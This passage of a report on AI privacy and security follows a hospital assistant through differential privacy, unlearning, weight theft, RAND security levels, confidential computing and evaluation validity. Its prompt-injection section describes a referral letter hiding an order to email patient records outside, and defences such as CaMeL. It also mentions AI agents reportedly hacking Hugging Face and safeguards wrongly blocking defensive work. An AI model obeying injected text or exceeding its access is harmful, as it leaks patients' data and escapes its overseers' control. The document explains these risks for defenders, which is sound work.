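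Tests for exact copies also miss some memorisation. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage that a model had no chance of reproducing exactly, but an 86% chance of reproducing with at most five small edits. A filter that blocked only exact matches would let the edited version through, even though a sentence from a patient's notes exposes the patient almost as much with one word changed.

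### Differential privacy and its price

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the result of training. As *Selective Differential Privacy for Language Modeling* (2021) explains, the aim is to hide whether an individual record is in the data at all. Let M be a training procedure with some randomness in it, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set S of possible results,

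Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Apart from that allowance, including a record can make any result at most e^ε times as likely. This factor is about 2.7 when ε = 1 and about 2,981 when ε = 8.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient's note was in the training data. After studying the model, the attacker can be at most 73% sure if ε = 1, but could be 99.97% sure if ε = 8. These are worst cases, and real attacks are usually much less successful, but the formal guarantee at ε = 8 offers almost no protection.

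The usual method modifies ordinary training. For each example, the algorithm calculates the gradient, the list of changes to the weights that would reduce the loss on that example. It shrinks any gradient longer than a limit C, sums the gradients, and adds random noise in proportion to C before changing the weights. The limit stops one unusual example from having a large effect, and the noise hides the effect that remains, along with some of what the model should learn. Larger batches help because the useful parts of many gradients add up while the noise stays the same, but they require more computation.

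Carlini and colleagues noted in 2020 that private training often makes a model less accurate, and that leading models such as GPT-3 did not use it. The best test since then is VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained privately from the start. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or a factor of about 7.4. Each update used about 518,000 sequences. The team chose the settings using formulas that extend the work of McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* on the trade-off between computation, privacy and performance.

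When Sinha and colleagues tested about a million samples of the training data, they found no memorised text, though they did find some in every non-private Gemma model. The loss of performance was large:

| Model | ARC-Easy (school science) | HellaSwag (everyday situations) | TriviaQA (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | 51.8 | 39.1 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion, not private | 71.3 | 61.0 | 39.8 |
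| GPT-2, 1.5 billion, not private | 51.1 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues estimate that models trained with differential privacy lag roughly five years behind those trained without it, since VaultGemma performs about as well as GPT-2, which dates from 2019. VaultGemma shows that a whole model can be pretrained with a small ε, which is real progress since 2020. But a hospital choosing a model in 2026 would be unlikely to consider one that performs like GPT-2.

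The missing knowledge can also lead to false statements. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) found that VaultGemma produced more of these than the non-private Gemma models. The researchers also fine-tuned an older model, GPT-J, on Wikipedia articles about AI topics that were mostly new to it. The articles supported 32.9% of the model's claims before fine-tuning, 37.7% after fine-tuning without differential privacy, and 31.6% after fine-tuning with ε = 8, so the private model had apparently learned nothing useful about these topics. A private model learned a fact only if the fact appeared several times in the data.

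Adding noise during training to limit memorisation causes problems in medicine, because a training algorithm can't distinguish a patient's phone number that appears in three notes from a rare drug's dose that appears in three guidelines. Noise strong enough to hide the phone number will probably also hide the dose, and the assistant may then give a made-up one.

The results for fine-tuning are more encouraging on privacy. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, put 800 email addresses and phone numbers into the training data of four small models, repeating each between one and 50 times. They then prompted the models with the text just before each value and checked whether the reply contained it. Without privacy protection, two of the models reproduced at least half of the values repeated ten times. With protection at ε = 5, none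 of the four reproduced any, even after 50 repetitions. The loss of performance varied between models.

The formal guarantee doesn't explain this result. It applies to one record at a time, and protecting k records together multiplies ε by k. *Differentially Private Language Models Benefit from Public Pre-training* (2020) uses this rule for people who contribute several sentences. For 50 copies, ε = 5 becomes ε = 250, which is too weak a guarantee to rule anything out. The noise evidently gives more protection than can be proved, at least against the attacks Noor and colleagues tried. They also found that a strong membership signal does not reliably identify which values an attacker can extract, so a hospital would need to test for both membership signals and extractable values.

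### Removing what a model has learned

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen data or knowledge from a trained model, ideally without repeating the expensive pretraining. Many methods fine-tune the model to make the unwanted text less likely while trying to preserve everything else. People disagree about what counts as success, and the main tests can produce different results.

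| Test | A model passes if | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | It behaves like a model trained without the data | Someone has to train that model for comparison |
| Output | It no longer gives the information when asked | Another wording may still work |
| Membership | Nobody can distinguish the deleted records from records it never saw | The knowledge may remain after traces of the records have gone |
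| Relearning | It needs as much fine-tuning to acquire the knowledge as a model that never had it | The result depends on how hard the testers try |

The retraining test is the strictest test of data deletion, but it can't require identical weights. Zingg and colleagues note that leading developers' training is not deterministic, so two runs on the same data produce different weights. The test therefore has to compare the range of models that deletion might produce with the range that retraining without the data might produce, much as differential privacy compares ranges of outputs. A model trained with differential privacy at a very small ε nearly passes the test for any single record before anything is deleted, because that record had little effect on the model.

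Suppose the hospital's supplier uses unlearning to remove a patient's phone number from the assistant, which then refuses to give it. The assistant passes the output test. But if a little fine-tuning on other patients' contact details makes the number reappear, the assistant fails the relearning test, because the unlearning had only suppressed the number. Suppression may be enough when the model runs on the supplier's own servers, but it isn't enough for an open-weight model, because anyone can fine-tune it.

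The agendas include a stronger goal. Casper and Mindermann list "tamper resistant unlearning" among their priorities for biological and chemical security. They want methods that durably remove dangerous knowledge from openly released models, and tests to confirm that nobody can easily train it back in. But Zingg and colleagues, reviewing the research in October 2026, conclude that unlearning is not robust and that a lasting repair would probably require retraining. Testers can measure progress by counting how many examples or hours of fine-tuning it takes to restore the knowledge, though there is no agreed number that counts as enough.

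### Leaving it out from the start

Developers can also filter the pretraining data so that the model never learns the material. For open-weight models, Casper and Mindermann call this "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release". Someone who fine-tunes a model after unlearning may only have to uncover knowledge that is still there, but with a filtered model they have to find the knowledge elsewhere and train the model on it. Casper and Mindermann want developers to share filters for weapons-related content and child sexual abuse material.

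Filtering training data is probably better at removing broad knowledge than at preventing backdoors. A filter that misses one in a hundred documents about a complicated laboratory technique leaves only scattered fragments of it in the data, but the same miss rate for poisoned documents may leave enough of them to create a backdoor.

Like refusals, filtering training data also affects legitimate users, such as a hospital toxicologist. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example by pasting in a paper. Developers have to choose what to filter before training, so they can't use filtering to meet a deletion request that arrives afterwards.

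### One fact in ten documents

Deletion is simplest when a person's information sits in a single record. Suppose a patient asks the hospital to remove the fact that she carries the gene for Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder. The fact appears in ten documents, including her own notes, her brother's family history, two referral letters, a social worker's report and a local newspaper's story about a charity run. The hospital's supplier used nine of them for fine-tuning, and the pretrained model's developer had already collected the newspaper story.

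Deleting her own notes and retraining would satisfy the retraining test for those notes, but the new model could still learn the same fact from the other documents. Differential privacy also protects a fact less when it appears in several documents. If each document has a guarantee of ε = 1, ten documents together have ε = 10, and the permitted factor rises from 2.7 to about 22,000. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues more generally that private information can span data from several people, so withholding any one unit of data cannot guarantee privacy.

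Removing the fact itself would require finding every document that states or implies it. A search for her name would miss a note that reads only "sister tested positive". The brother's family history is also part of his medical record, and his doctors need it because he may carry the gene too, so deleting it to protect her could harm him. No unlearning algorithm can settle that conflict, because somebody must first decide which data or knowledge to remove.

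The supplier could instead block any reply that links her name to the disease. This is quick and covers all ten documents at once. But it works only while the supplier controls the system, and the supplier would have to keep a list of the facts that people wanted it to forget.

The hospital would do better to keep patient records out of the model's training and put them in a searchable store that the assistant consults. The hospital can then delete a record on the day of the request, and limit who sees the brother's notes without changing the model. But the newspaper story is still in the pretraining data, and only the model's developer can do anything about it.

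## Security of model weights and of AI agents

The developer of the hospital's model can correct it, filter its answers and block people who abuse it, but only while the developer controls every copy of the weights. Anyone who steals a copy can run the model without these safeguards. An attacker without access to the weights may still be able to take control of what an AI agent does.

### What a thief gets

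A model's weights are the product of its developer's spending on data, algorithms and computing power. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the architecture (the arrangement of the model's calculations) and enough chips to run the model. RAND notes that the thief might work out the architecture from the weights, and puts the cost of running the model at under half a cent per thousand tokens.

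RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to protect than a developer's other secrets. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and much of the training data comes from public websites. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and most people who work with them never need to copy them.

Model weights are large files, so limiting the bandwidth out of a data centre makes them slow to steal. If the weights take up two terabytes and the only outgoing connection carries one megabyte per second, copying them would take about 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. The same connection could still carry more than 100,000 words of answers every second. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and a serious burden on legitimate work.

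### Five levels of protection

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights. They include exploiting unpatched software, using stolen passwords, bribing people, breaking in with weapons and using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a device. The experts estimated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker. Eight of the methods are probably beyond criminals and insiders but within reach of states.

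RAND then defined a security level (SL) for each class of attacker. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
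| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network except when serving customers; eight independent layers |

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about higher levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some insisted on a few dozen at most. RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

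RAND's levels are closer to a usable requirement than most entries in the agendas, because they specify the attacker and the security measures, and an assessor can use them to look for gaps. They don't specify which models need which level, but developers have partly addressed this in voluntary policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes how companies commit in these policies to stronger weight security as their models approach dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

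### Where the leading companies stand

In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. If the ratings are right, the companies can resist ordinary criminals but probably not a capable intelligence agency. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) adds that Anthropic called for more investment against state-backed threats and OpenAI said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

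The delay is probably for commercial reasons. Strict access controls slow researchers down, and a company that adopts them alone may fall behind its rivals. SL5 also requires buildings and hardware that companies can't add at short notice. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes more than 50 participants from AI companies, chip suppliers, data centres and the national security community who are working on a roadmap and a standard. A first version of the standard focuses on the slowest items, such as construction and hardware procurement, so that companies could still reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

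Even perfect protection of the weights would leave two other routes open. One is distillation, in which a competitor collects a model's answers and trains another model on them. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports the three American agencies' claim that six companies based in China did this on a large scale with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. Securing the weights cannot prevent distillation, because customers have to receive answers. A developer can limit the number of queries per account and look for suspicious patterns, but a competitor can open more accounts.

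Attackers can also steal the know-how for building a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the 2024 framework to training techniques and design knowledge, with 44 attack methods and another five levels. Know-how is harder to protect than a file because someone can pass on a valuable technique in a short conversation.

### Confidential computing

Encryption can protect weights on a disk or in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. An intruder who controls the server at that moment may be able to read them from memory. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, would solve this in principle, but it is currently practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters. The largest models have hundreds of billions or more.

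Confidential computing instead confines the decrypted weights to a protected area of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment, that even the server's operating system can't read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains how a developer can use it to run a model on another company's machines. A typical sequence is:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts the key in a key-management service.
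2. When the server starts, its hardware takes a digital fingerprint of each piece of software, beginning with the start-up code.
3. The hardware signs the fingerprints with a private key that the software can't read.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the approved software. This check is called remote attestation.
5. If everything matches, the service releases the decryption key to the protected area, which decrypts the weights and runs the model.

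If someone has altered the software, its fingerprints change and the key is not released. The same technique can protect the hospital's patient notes from the cloud company, though Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat protecting customers' data and protecting weights as separate design problems.

RAND's requirements for SL4 are stricter than this basic sequence. The hardware must resist physical attack, the key must be generated inside the protected area and stay there, and auditors must have examined the software for leaks. The audit matters because attestation shows which program is running, not whether it is safe, so approved software with a flaw that leaks weights will still pass the check. An unprotected backup of the weights would also defeat these protections, and everyone has to trust the chip maker to keep its signing keys secret.

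In 2024 RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing as a next step but thought it wasn't ready for production use. The hardware has since improved. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes chips that extend the protected area across up to eight processors. In NVIDIA's tests on a model with 397 billion parameters, the protection reduced output by 1% to 7.5%. NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance but reached that in only two of the 14 settings. Even a 7.5% loss is modest, though, when the model being protected cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

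Speed therefore no longer looks like the main obstacle to running models this way, but Zingg and colleagues report that attested training has been shown to be viable only for small models and for fine-tuning. Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs, counts wide adoption of confidential computing among the most important priorities in AI security. Its support for RAND's view is not fully independent, because its co-founder Dan Lahav also co-wrote the 2024 RAND report.

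### Giving the weights away

None of this applies to a developer that publishes its weights. Theft and publication both put a model beyond its developer's control, but they benefit different people. A thief will probably keep the weights secret and gain an advantage over everyone else. Publication gives the weights to criminals and hostile states, but also to hospitals, universities and the people who defend computer networks.

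A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines, so patient notes never leave the building, and can adapt the model to its own guidelines. Zingg and colleagues add that no supplier can withdraw the model later. Open weights also let researchers examine the model directly and repeat one another's experiments. For example, the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 let independent groups do safety research on a model close in capability to the leading ones.

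Safeguards on closed models can also hinder defenders. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that after OpenAI agents hacked into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading closed models. The models' safeguards misclassified this work as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA but not Anthropic, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights.

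One argument against releasing a model's weights is that anyone can then remove its safeguards, and nobody can see what they do next. When Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, it banned and reported their accounts, but the publisher of an open-weight model has no accounts to ban. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) notes that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

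Flaws are harder to fix in a model than in open-source software, which supporters of openness sometimes use as a comparison because many reviewers find and fix its flaws. Programmers can repair a line of code easily, whereas a lasting repair to a model probably means retraining it, as Zingg and colleagues point out.

The harm from releasing a model's weights depends on what else is available. If an equally capable open model already exists, one more adds little risk. The decision is difficult when a model would be the first to make a dangerous ability freely available. Casper and Mindermann put open-weight models three to 12 months behind the leading closed ones, so such decisions come up soon after each advance. A developer that is unsure has reason to wait, because it can't recall the weights once they are published.

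### Safeguards that survive modification

Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems for open-weight models, in five groups:

- Training data: which harms filtering prevents, how to do it at scale, and whether models can develop dangerous abilities from harmless material
- Training methods: making safeguards hard to remove, changing particular beliefs without side effects, and stopping models from using harmful information that they look up
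- Evaluation: standard tests in which testers modify the model, the choice of worst-case modifications, efficient ways to find strong attacks, and ways to check thousands of models
- Staged release: keeping part of a model on the developer's servers, making that affordable, and tying a model to particular hardware or encrypting it
- Tracing: durable watermarks, methods for working out which model descends from which, and proofs of how a developer trained a model

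Filtering is the most promising so far, at least for whole fields of science, but it has to happen before or during training. Methods that work on a finished model have a harder task. Many of them simulate an attacker during training, which one can write as

min over θ of [ L(θ) + λ × max over a in 𝒜 of H(a(θ)) ]

- L(θ) is the model's ordinary loss, which keeps it useful.
- a is one modification, such as a short run of harmful fine-tuning, and a(θ) is the modified model.
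- 𝒜 is the set of modifications that the developer simulates.
- H measures how well the modified model does the harmful task, and λ sets how much that matters.

The inner maximum resembles the one in adversarial training, except that the attacker changes the weights instead of the input. Both methods can train against only some of the possible attacks, and this weakness is worse here because an attacker with the weights can choose any data, training settings and number of steps, or can prune the network or merge it with another model. Casper and colleagues observe that existing methods train against only a narrow class of these changes.

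Developers of these defences often report that their models withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best ones last only several hundred steps. Models that last longer have often lost general knowledge and fluency. An attacker may need only a few minutes and tens of dollars to break even a defence that lasts thousands of steps, unless suitable training data are hard to get. A realistic aim is therefore to increase the time, money or data that an attack requires, but nobody has established how much of an increase would deter attackers.

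Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten of the most downloaded open model families released between January and October 2025. Six mentioned some safety-related selection of training data. Only one, OpenAI's gpt-oss, reported tests in which the developer fine-tuned its own model for harm before release. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or tracing. Some developers may have done this work without reporting it, but a hospital that wants to compare two open models on these points has almost no published information to use.

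### When a letter gives orders

Even if the hospital protects the weights perfectly, it can still lose control of its assistant once the assistant can act. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) explains how an agent works. A program called a wrapper sends the user's request to the model along with a list of tools, such as one that searches records and another that sends email. The model replies with the name of a tool to use. The wrapper runs the tool, returns the result to the model, and repeats the process until the model has finished.

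The model receives everything as one stream of text, including the doctor's request, the tool descriptions and the contents of a referral letter. If the letter contains a hidden instruction to email the patient's record to an outside address, and the model treats it as a request, the wrapper will send the email. This attack is called prompt injection. Databases once had a similar problem, when attackers typed commands into form fields meant for names. Programmers largely solved it by sending commands and data to the database separately, but a language model has no separate channel for data.

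The assistant also can't simply ignore instructions in documents. A referral letter may contain a legitimate request for the hospital to repeat a blood test, and a clinical guideline consists mostly of instructions. Whether the assistant should follow them depends on what the doctor wants.

Agendas written before 2023 scarcely mention prompt injection because models did not yet combine the three abilities that make it dangerous, which are following written instructions, reading material from strangers and acting without asking for approval. The programmer Simon Willison named the attack only in September 2022. The Beijing academy's 2022 roadmap covers attackers who alter inputs or training data to cause errors, but the usual error at the time was a wrong label or a bad piece of text that a person would read.

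Research on agents' security grew rapidly the following year. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and found nearly four on attacks for every one on defences. About two-thirds of the papers were about what agents take in, including prompt injection. Under 5%, or about four papers, were about what agents do, such as misusing tools or escaping from a restricted environment. Agents' actions seem to deserve more research than their inputs, since the damage happens when the agent acts.

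### Train the model or restrict the system?

One response is to train models to recognise and resist injected instructions. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to rank instructions by source, with the developer's first, the user's second and those in outside material last. This approach lets the agent keep all its abilities, and the protection applies to every task. But training doesn't guarantee that the agent will resist an attack, for the same reasons that it doesn't stop every jailbreak, and an attacker can try as many times as they like.

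The other response is to assume that the model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions, and to build the system so that this does little harm. Rescorla calls this approach current best practice and recommends it even where there is no attacker, because models also misbehave on their own.

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, mainly from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, presented a well-known design of this kind, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL uses two models and an ordinary program that controls what they can do. Suppose a doctor asks the assistant to send Mrs Rossi's blood results to the family doctor named in her referral letter.

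1. A planning model reads the doctor's request but never sees the letter. It writes a short program: open the letter, find the family doctor's email address, fetch the blood results, send them to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. To find the address, the interpreter gives the letter to a reading model. This model has no tools and can only return a value of the expected type, here an email address.
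4. The interpreter labels every value with its origin and with who may see it. The address carries the label "from the letter", and the results carry the label "Mrs Rossi's medical data".
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the hospital's rules. One might allow medical data to go only to addresses in the hospital's directory of doctors, and require the user's approval for any other address.

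If the letter contains a hidden order to send every patient's record to a stranger, the reading model may follow it, but that model cannot fetch records or send email, and the plan has no step that would carry the order out. The worst the model can do is return the stranger's address in place of the family doctor's. The interpreter then finds that the address isn't in the directory and asks the doctor. The protection works however persuasive the hidden text is, because it doesn't depend on either model recognising an attack.

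Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks that includes injected instructions. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system. It also used nearly three times as many tokens on a typical task, which makes it slower and more expensive.

The loss is likely to be greater in jobs where the plan depends on what the agent reads. A doctor who says "deal with whatever is in my inbox" gives the planning model almost nothing to plan with. Somebody also has to write the rules, and if the rules are too strict, doctors will get so many approval requests that they stop reading them. The proof covers where data may go and which tools may run, but not whether the data are true, so a letter with a false dose could still introduce an error into the assistant's summary.

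It makes sense for a hospital to use both approaches, for different purposes. Training can reduce the number of misleading summaries, which no rule about email will catch. Actions that are hard to reverse, such as releasing records or changing prescriptions, should depend on rules that hold even when the model has been fooled.

### Least privilege and traceable identity

CaMeL is one way to apply least privilege, the Singapore report's principle that an agent gets only the access it needs. The principle is much older than AI, and RAND includes it even at SL1. For example, an assistant that summarises a patient's notes should be able to read those notes, but it doesn't need to read other patients' records or send email.

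Agents make this harder because people buy them for tasks that nobody has listed in advance. It is better to grant access for each task and withdraw it afterwards, though granting broad access once and leaving it in place is easier. The hospital also has to consider combinations of permissions. Reading private records, reading letters from strangers and sending email may each be acceptable, but an agent that can do all three can leak records to anyone who writes it a letter. *Securing AI Systems* (2026), the National Academies' programme for a meeting in April 2026, lists least privilege among the established principles that may need adapting for AI.

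Traceable identity lets people tell which agent took an action and on whose behalf. If the assistant works through a nurse's login, the records will show that the nurse opened 400 files overnight. If it has its own login, linked to the nurse who gave it the task, the hospital can see what happened and shut off that one agent without locking out the nurse. Traceable identity doesn't stop the first bad action, so least privilege is still needed. Casper and Mindermann list infrastructure for identifying and authenticating agents among the research priorities, and observe that responsibility is spread across developers, deployers, cloud companies and open-source projects. If an agent passes work to another company's agent, there may therefore be no single organisation that can trace what happened.

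Limits on access also help when no outsider is involved. For example, an agent asked to test the hospital's software for weaknesses might go on to attack another company's system. Denying the agent a connection to that system would prevent the attack, but training it to distrust strangers' text would not, because nobody has planted an instruction.

An attacker might also take over an agent by deceiving or bribing an employee who controls it. RAND's SL3 requires more than one person to authorise sensitive actions, because an attacker may deceive or recruit any one employee. The hospital can apply the same rule to its assistant by requiring a second person to approve any bulk release of records, with the approval given through a system that the assistant can't access.

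## Evaluation: what tests can and cannot show

Before the hospital gives its assistant access to patient records, it will want to see test results. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Several different activities go by that name or stand in for it:

- A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models.
- A capability test looks for the best a model can do, such as working out a dose for a patient with kidney failure.
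- A test of tendencies looks at what a model usually does when it has a choice, such as whether it guesses at an illegible note or admits that it can't read it.
- Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system has some property for every input in a stated set.

Only a proof covers inputs that nobody has tried. Yuan and colleagues called formal verification of big models "nontrivial" in 2022, and existing proofs for image classifiers cover only small changes to pixels. A proof for a chatbot would also require writing "gives safe advice" as a formula, which nobody knows how to do. The hospital will therefore have to rely on tests.

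### Does the test measure what its name says?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports claims about what the test is supposed to measure. A high score on medical exam questions is decent evidence that the assistant has medical knowledge, but poor evidence that it will notice when a note belongs to a different patient.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. They used keywords and a language model to narrow 46,114 articles from six leading conferences to 522, and 29 experts then made the final selection and assessed each benchmark. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" tend to be. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates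 or statistical tests to compare models, and only 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid.

These percentages are rough, because two reviewers who read the same 46 articles agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so it doesn't show whether those are better.

Some flaws in benchmarks are easy to miss. Exams designed to be taken without a calculator use convenient numbers, so a model's score on them doesn't predict how it will do with awkward ones. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, to be generally valid, but models did significantly worse on new problems of the same kind, probably because the originals had leaked into their training data.

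In 2022, Yuan and colleagues proposed nine guidelines for benchmark data, including accurate labels, a balanced mix of answers and tasks that require the ability being tested. They also cited research finding that BERT, an early language model, owed some of its success to irrelevant clues, such as the word "no". Judging by the 53% figure, many benchmark designers still offer no argument for their benchmarks' validity.

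### Safety scores that track capability

In 2024 Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, investigated whether safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general capability. Their method had three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and put them on a common scale.
2. They found the weighted sum of those scores that varies most between models, known as the first principal component. It captured about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score.
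3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

The correlation is 100% if the rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

| Benchmark | What a high score should mean | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises moral considerations | 82% |
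| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get around its safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just agree with the user | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. A company could therefore raise these scores by training a larger model and advertise the result as progress on safety. The researchers called this safetywashing and recommended reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability.

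The formula a test uses can matter as much as the subject it measures. Across models, the Brier score, which mixes calibration with accuracy, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration alone had a 20.1% correlation.

If more capable models really do repeat fewer misconceptions, the hospital's patients benefit whatever the cause. The high correlation matters more to someone funding safety research, who needs to know whether the research produced the improvement or whether it would have come with the next model anyway.

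In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Safety benchmarks on the same subject, such as bias or refusal of harmful requests, often barely agreed. In a subset of the benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did. They caution that benchmarks may agree weakly because a concept has several aspects, not because the tests are bad.

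They also found that accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, tracked reasoning tests more closely than other bias tests. In one BBQ item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Recent commercial releases often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias.

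Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four safety benchmarks for agents. One of them, R-Judge, has a model read records of agents' actions and label each record safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model finds). A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1, and its precision is simply π, the share of records that are unsafe. Its score is therefore

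F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

With π = 0.527, this comes to 0.690, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models. A hospital that chose its monitoring software by this score could end up with software that sounds the alarm constantly.

Wang and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with correlations between benchmarks. They saw an apparent trade-off between two of the safety scores with seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but it disappeared with 18 (+0.02). Ren and colleagues' sample of 26 chat models was not large either.

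### No failures in 300 trials

Even a valid test covers only some of the situations in which a model will be used, so it gives a lower bound on how bad the worst case is. If the largest error in testing was a double dose, the worst possible error is at least that large, and the results can't rule out a tenfold dose.

Tests can put an upper limit on how often a model fails, but a weak one. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

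p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

An assistant that completes 300 trials without a failure may still fail up to about 1% of the time, which would mean 100,000 failures over ten million uses. Lowering that upper limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and lowering it to one in ten million takes about 30 million.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble real use. Testers weaken the first assumption when they reword each of 30 questions ten times. If the model treats all the versions alike, they have effectively run 30 trials, not 300, and the limit is about 10%.

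An attacker violates the second assumption by choosing the rare inputs that cause a failure, so the failure rate on random questions does not indicate the risk from an attack.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test that finds no harm should change our estimate of a model's risk. Suppose a model's rate of harmful answers is either 1% or 0.5%, and 520 prompts produce no harmful answers. The odds that the model has the higher rate fall by a factor of almost 14. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result cuts the odds by only 23%. Existing benchmarks are therefore large enough to test for common harms but much too small to test for rare catastrophic ones.

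Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, finds that skilled attackers can provide much stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. If a team can break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones, its failure to break a model lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. A fixed list would need roughly 4,400 prompts to match that when the suspected rate is 0.1%. The 90% and 10% are illustrative, and a real team would have to establish its own figures on models already known to be safe or unsafe.

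Another way to learn more from the same number of questions is to ask each one many times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability p that a given question produces the unwanted behaviour, even if it is far below 1%. They convert each p to a score ψ = −log(−log p), take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line:

log(share of questions scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

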